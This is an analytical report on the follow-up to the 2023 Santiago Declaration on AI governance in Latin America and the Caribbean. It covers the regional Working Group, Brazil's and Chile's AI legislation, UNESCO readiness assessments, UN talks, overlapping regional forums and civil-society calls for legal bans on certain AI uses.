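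The playbook is meant for incidents that need a rapid response. If a fake recording of a presidential candidate spread two days before a vote, for example, a good playbook would tell the electoral authority whom to call, how to have the recording examined and how to warn the public without spreading it further. If the same recording or method had already appeared in a neighbouring country, the specialists could pass on what had worked there. The authority would still have to act under national law, and neither the specialists nor the Working Group could order a platform to remove anything.

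Luciana Benotti, the Córdoba computer scientist who backed the researchers' letter in 2023, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in the output of generative AI models. People will have to make that judgment themselves, often in a hurry, which is a good reason to agree on procedures before an election.

Burbano also said that the number of countries that turn the commitments into concrete public policies matters more to UNESCO than the number of documents. By that standard, completing all eleven products would not have been enough to make the first roadmap a success.

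### Dropped, postponed or replaced?

The Working Group seems to have replaced the council in practice, although the ministers have not clearly abandoned the idea. In 2023 the group was a temporary body meant to help create the council. It has been permanent since 2024, and the duties it was given in Montevideo did not include preparing a council.

The evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The OECD's summary describes the Santo Domingo oversight arrangements in some detail and does not mention a council. The OECD is unlikely to have left out a council that the ministers had founded, but it could easily have omitted a brief phrase keeping one as a distant aim. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap*, a statement of 2 July 2026, describes member states as "strengthening the regional cooperation architecture". That could refer to almost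 any institution, though most likely it refers to the newly permanent Working Group.

The ministers in Montevideo neither set a new date for the council nor renewed the promise to create it, as they normally would if they were postponing it. But the 2023 decision had no deadline, so no government has broken it, and the ministers could return to it at any summit. The group's terms of reference would be a natural place to keep the proposal open.

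The lack of a council may matter less than it seems. The ministers never gave the proposed council any powers, and without powers it might have produced much the same studies, courses and playbooks, with the same UNESCO and CAF support. Negotiating its membership and funding would also have taken time. The Working Group avoided that delay and could start on a roadmap within a year.

The argument for a council is strongest when the region needs quick political decisions. Focal points can prepare a common position on AI, but their ministers must approve it, and the ministers can meet jointly only when a country is ready to host. This series of summits included no joint ministerial meeting between October 2024 and June 2026. A council with fixed members and the right to meet online could have approved a new roadmap when the old one ran out. The ministers could make the Working Group's summits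 just as flexible without founding a council, by agreeing to meet by video if the host is running late.

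## Has it changed national law or the region's voice abroad?

The clearest sign of the declaration's influence on national policy is in Chile, whose government organised the summit. Brazil and Peru were already working on AI laws before the declaration. Several signatories have been prominent in the UN's talks on AI, but in the best-known cases they acted alone or through larger groups of developing countries.

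### Brazil's bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is older than the declaration. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), and it builds on the work of a commission of legal experts that the Senate's president set up in 2022. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), a committee transcript, records the senators' seventh meeting on the subject on 19 October 2023, five days before the signing in Santiago.

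The bill's content also suggests that it drew on the EU's AI Act rather than the Santiago Declaration. The version that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to the level of risk they pose to human life and fundamental rights, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The AI Act is built around risk categories, while the declaration has none. At a hearing transcribed by Senado Federal, one speaker called the EU the usual point of comparison in Brazil's debate on regulation. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Hungria studies how closely the bill matches international models, including the EU's. The declaration may have helped the bill's supporters a little by showing that neighbouring countries were considering similar laws.

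The bill reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025 and has been there ever since. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings on it, held by a special committee between May and September 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed it again, until after that year's elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

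The bill was still stuck on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames deputies close to the big technology companies. Leitão says the companies plan to delay the vote as long as possible and then, if necessary, to strip the text of substance and leave its main questions to later regulation. The plan may fail, since by 3 December the Chamber had passed a bill on competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*), which Leitão had accused the same deputies of blocking.

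None of this delay breaches the Santiago Declaration, in which Brazil agreed only to begin an analysis.

### Chile's policy

Chile's updated national AI policy cites the declaration by name. The government approved the update in a decree dated 11 April 2024, less than six months after the summit, and published it the following January as Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025). In a passage on international cooperation, the ministry calls the declaration a milestone that created a space for regional leadership and allows Latin America and the Caribbean to speak with a common voice on AI. It also says the update drew on the results of the October 2023 forum and summit, and on advice from an expert committee and a Senate commission.

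Much of the rest comes from other sources. The definition of an AI system is the OECD's, and the seven guidelines, from human control to accountability, closely follow the wording of the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

UNESCO's RAM supplied much of the diagnosis, including the shortage of trained people and the count of fifteen data centres. More than 300 people joined discussions for the assessment between June and September 2023, so UNESCO was already influencing Chilean policy before the ministers met. Another 640 people answered an online consultation on governance and ethics in early 2024.

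A citation by Chile is also the weakest evidence of the declaration's influence, because Chile hosted the summit and had a strong reason to mention it afterwards. A similar passage in the policy of a country that had only sent a delegation would be stronger evidence.

The policy calls for a comprehensive legal framework for AI. In May 2024 the government sent Congress a bill that, like Brazil's, sorts systems by risk.

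### Peru, Jamaica and the count of readiness assessments

Peru's case resembles Brazil's. Its Congress passed a law to promote AI in July 2023, three months before the summit, so the declaration could not have influenced the law. It could have influenced the detailed rules, which the government issued in September 2025.

Jamaica, one of the smaller signatories, has published an assessment using UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), its most visible step. The signatories had agreed to consider using the RAM, so the number of completed assessments is a reasonable measure of how seriously they took the declaration.

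At least fourteen countries and territories in the region had completed a UNESCO AI readiness assessment by mid-2026, according to Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper from civil society groups and universities. The paper takes this figure from the 2026 edition of an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, not from UNESCO. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay finished first. Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru published theirs between April 2025 and the index's closing date.

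Twelve of the fourteen had signed in Santiago. That makes 12 of the 20 signatories, compared with only one of the 13 independent states that did not sign, Antigua and Barbuda. (Curaçao is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands.)

This large gap doesn't show that the declaration led to more assessments, because governments that already liked UNESCO's work were more likely both to sign and to carry one out. Most of the states that didn't sign are also small Caribbean countries, and few of those have completed a RAM whether they signed or not. Of the Caribbean Community's four signatories, only Jamaica is on the list. The declaration may have encouraged some of the later assessments, but Chile had done most of the work on its assessment before the signing, and Antigua and Barbuda completed one without signing.

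Completing a RAM does not guarantee good policy either. CAIDP scores countries on how well their AI policies protect democratic values. Argentina, which is not on the RAM list, scores 9, while Ecuador, which is, scores 4.5. Three years after Santiago, the scores Globethics quotes for signatories still ranged from 10 for Uruguay to 3 for Venezuela.

### A common voice at the United Nations

In 2023 Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, hoped that the region would enter the UN's talks on AI as a bloc. A bloc would help small countries most, because they cannot send specialists to every negotiation but could draw on a position prepared with their neighbours.

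The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in New York in September 2024, was an early opportunity for the region to take a joint position. It led to an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The second summit of the Santiago process opened in Montevideo eleven days after the New York meeting began, too late to influence the text, although ministers could have agreed a position at their August meeting in Cartagena. That November, the ministers at ECLAC's Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean only "took note" of the Compact, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval.

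When the UN launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Brazil's deputy ambassador, Norberto Moretti, supported the statement by the G77 and China, the UN's main alliance of developing countries. He also promoted a declaration on AI that the BRICS countries had adopted in July under Brazil's presidency, and invited all UN members to endorse it. His speech, published by Brazil's foreign ministry, did not mention a Latin American position.

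The speech shows which alliances Brazil wanted to emphasise, though one speech cannot prove that the region had no common position. The G77 and the BRICS both include China and carry more weight in world politics than twenty Latin American and Caribbean states. Brazil therefore has good reasons to take its ideas there first, but a regional bloc would be much weaker without Brazil, its largest member.

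Other signatories have gained influence by helping to run the talks. Moretti thanked Costa Rica and Spain for guiding the negotiations that led to the Dialogue. El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired its first session with Estonia's Rein Tammsaar in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. These posts give a country some say over the agenda and how the talks are run. But a chair is supposed to be neutral, so López could not also act as the region's advocate.

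The Dialogue's format may also make a bloc less necessary. Every government has equal representation, according to a UN press release for the opening (ONU, 2026). Small states can therefore be heard without a bloc, though they may still need one to get the outcomes they want.

In the written submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most of the region would share the governments' priority, and the Santiago signatories asked for much the same in 2023 when they called for better data, skills and computing. But governments elsewhere want this too, so it is hard to tell whether the region's summits made any difference.

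The organisations that prepared the Globethics paper tried to speak for the region. Thirty groups from ten countries, along with some international ones, contributed through a survey, an online seminar and a meeting at the Santo Domingo summit on 24 June. They then addressed their recommendations to the Dialogue. The summit made a modest contribution to a regional voice by giving them a place to meet less than two weeks before Geneva.

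### eLAC and the Ibero-American alliance

Two other forums now cover much of the same ground. The older is eLAC, ECLAC's digital agenda, whose ministers issued their own Santiago Declaration in November 2024. They welcomed joint regional efforts on AI governance and called for ethical frameworks that respect human rights, but mentioned neither UNESCO nor the 2023 declaration. The drafters almost certainly knew of the earlier declaration, since Chile hosted both meetings.

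According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), governments adopted eLAC's new agenda, which has 36 objectives and runs to 2028, at a conference in São Paulo on 2 December 2026. AI is now in its title, the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda. Twenty-four countries approved it under Brazil's new presidency, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026).

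The newer forum is the Ibero-American AI alliance, which ministers agreed to in Madrid in November 2026 and sent to their heads of state for adoption. Its members plan to share data, develop AI models in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and give one another access to computing power, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). Each country would decide what data to share and on what terms. The models can build on existing projects such as LATAM GPT, which Chile promotes, and Brazil's SoberanIA.

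| | Santiago process | eLAC | Ibero-American alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | UNESCO and CAF | ECLAC | Spain and the Ibero-American secretariat |
| Countries | Latin America and the Caribbean | Latin America and the Caribbean | Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra |
| What it adds | Ethics tools such as the RAM; work on disinformation | A wide digital and economic agenda, with follow-up by ECLAC | Joint work on language models and data |
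| What members must contribute | A focal point | No fixed contribution | Money or help in kind |

The Santiago process, eLAC and the alliance can reinforce one another on most subjects. A country could use the Santiago process to assess its institutions, eLAC to plan its infrastructure and the alliance to help build a model for its public services. The alliance is the most demanding of the three because countries that join must contribute something, so it could do more for the declaration's aims on data and computing than the Santiago summits have. However, it leaves out the English-speaking Caribbean, and Argentina and Paraguay have dissociated themselves from it.

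The overlap is greatest in computing. The first Santiago roadmap included a commitment to study the region's demand for high-performance computing. In São Paulo, ECLAC presented a study of high-performance computing in Latin America and the opportunities for cooperation. The alliance's members plan to match countries that need computing power with those that have spare capacity, without building anything new. None of the three forums has yet promised the region a new machine.

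Globethics recommends placing new work on computing, data and training within eLAC and the region's other existing institutions, so that it doesn't duplicate existing efforts and can outlast any single outside funder. That makes sense for computing, where ECLAC already tracks progress and reports to ministers. UNESCO is better suited to ethical assessments because it designed the tools for them.

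### The critics, and UNESCO's test

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's Universidad de la República, considers regional agreements fundamental because AI is a "geopolitical issue". But in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, he objected that the 2026 agreement from Santo Domingo lacks the word "sovereignty", which he takes to imply using knowledge produced by and for the region.

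The region's governments don't seem to object to the word "sovereignty". Digital sovereignty is one of the Madrid alliance's purposes, and Brazil's BRICS declaration calls it paramount. Speaking in São Paulo, ECLAC's Marco Llinás said that in practice it means countries should be able to make informed purchases of technology, choose among several suppliers, and keep some control over the data in the data centres they host. By that definition, ministers could add the word to the next Santiago text and leave the region as dependent as before, so Lecumberry's criticism is strongest as a complaint about the missing projects.

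In *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global* (2026), Flavio Salazar Onfray, who was Chile's science minister in 2022, is more worried about politics. He thinks the region could contribute a lot to world debates, for instance from its public health systems and its long experience of inequality, but argues that its voice will stay fragmented until regional cooperation grows stronger.

Defenders of the summits can answer that they are that kind of cooperation, and that more than 20 countries still attend. But countries can meet regularly without agreeing on a position, and Latin America does not yet seem to have a common one. Llinás was still urging the region to speak "con una sola voz" (with one voice) in December 2026, more than three years after Etcheverry expressed much the same hope.

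The organisations behind the Globethics paper want something firmer, in the form of seven legal bans with no exceptions:

- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass biometric surveillance, and remote biometric identification in public places
- social scoring
- predictive policing based on profiling
- sorting people by race, beliefs, health or similar traits from their biometric data
- emotion recognition in jobs, schools, migration and policing
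- decisive rulings on matters such as credit, work, benefits or justice without real human oversight, transparency or a way to appeal

Under the second ban, a government could not defend facial recognition cameras on the grounds that police were looking for only a few suspects. An obvious objection is that many governments would refuse to sign such bans. Globethics cites concerns about facial recognition in Argentina, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, and the last two have each hosted a summit. Their ministers would have had to ask their own police to give up the technology. This makes the bans more urgent for the people being filmed, but also means that a meeting that works by consensus is less likely to adopt them.

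UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano would judge the process by countries' concrete policies. She told SciDev.Net that AI often spreads faster than institutions can regulate it, and that she expects the new roadmap to give governments practical tools for designing and evaluating their rules. This partly answers the demand for bans, since a government with weak institutions would struggle to enforce one.

But Burbano's test cannot show whether the declaration influenced a country's policy. If Brazil's Congress passed its bill next month, UNESCO could count one more country with a concrete policy, even though the bill is older than the declaration. A fair count would have to show what each government changed because of the summits, such as a rule taken from a RAM or a guide its officials now use.

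Globethics has proposed that, as a start, civil society and universities work with governments to publish indicators and regular progress reports, with one report due before the next ministerial summit. Ministers could agree to this without accepting any bans.
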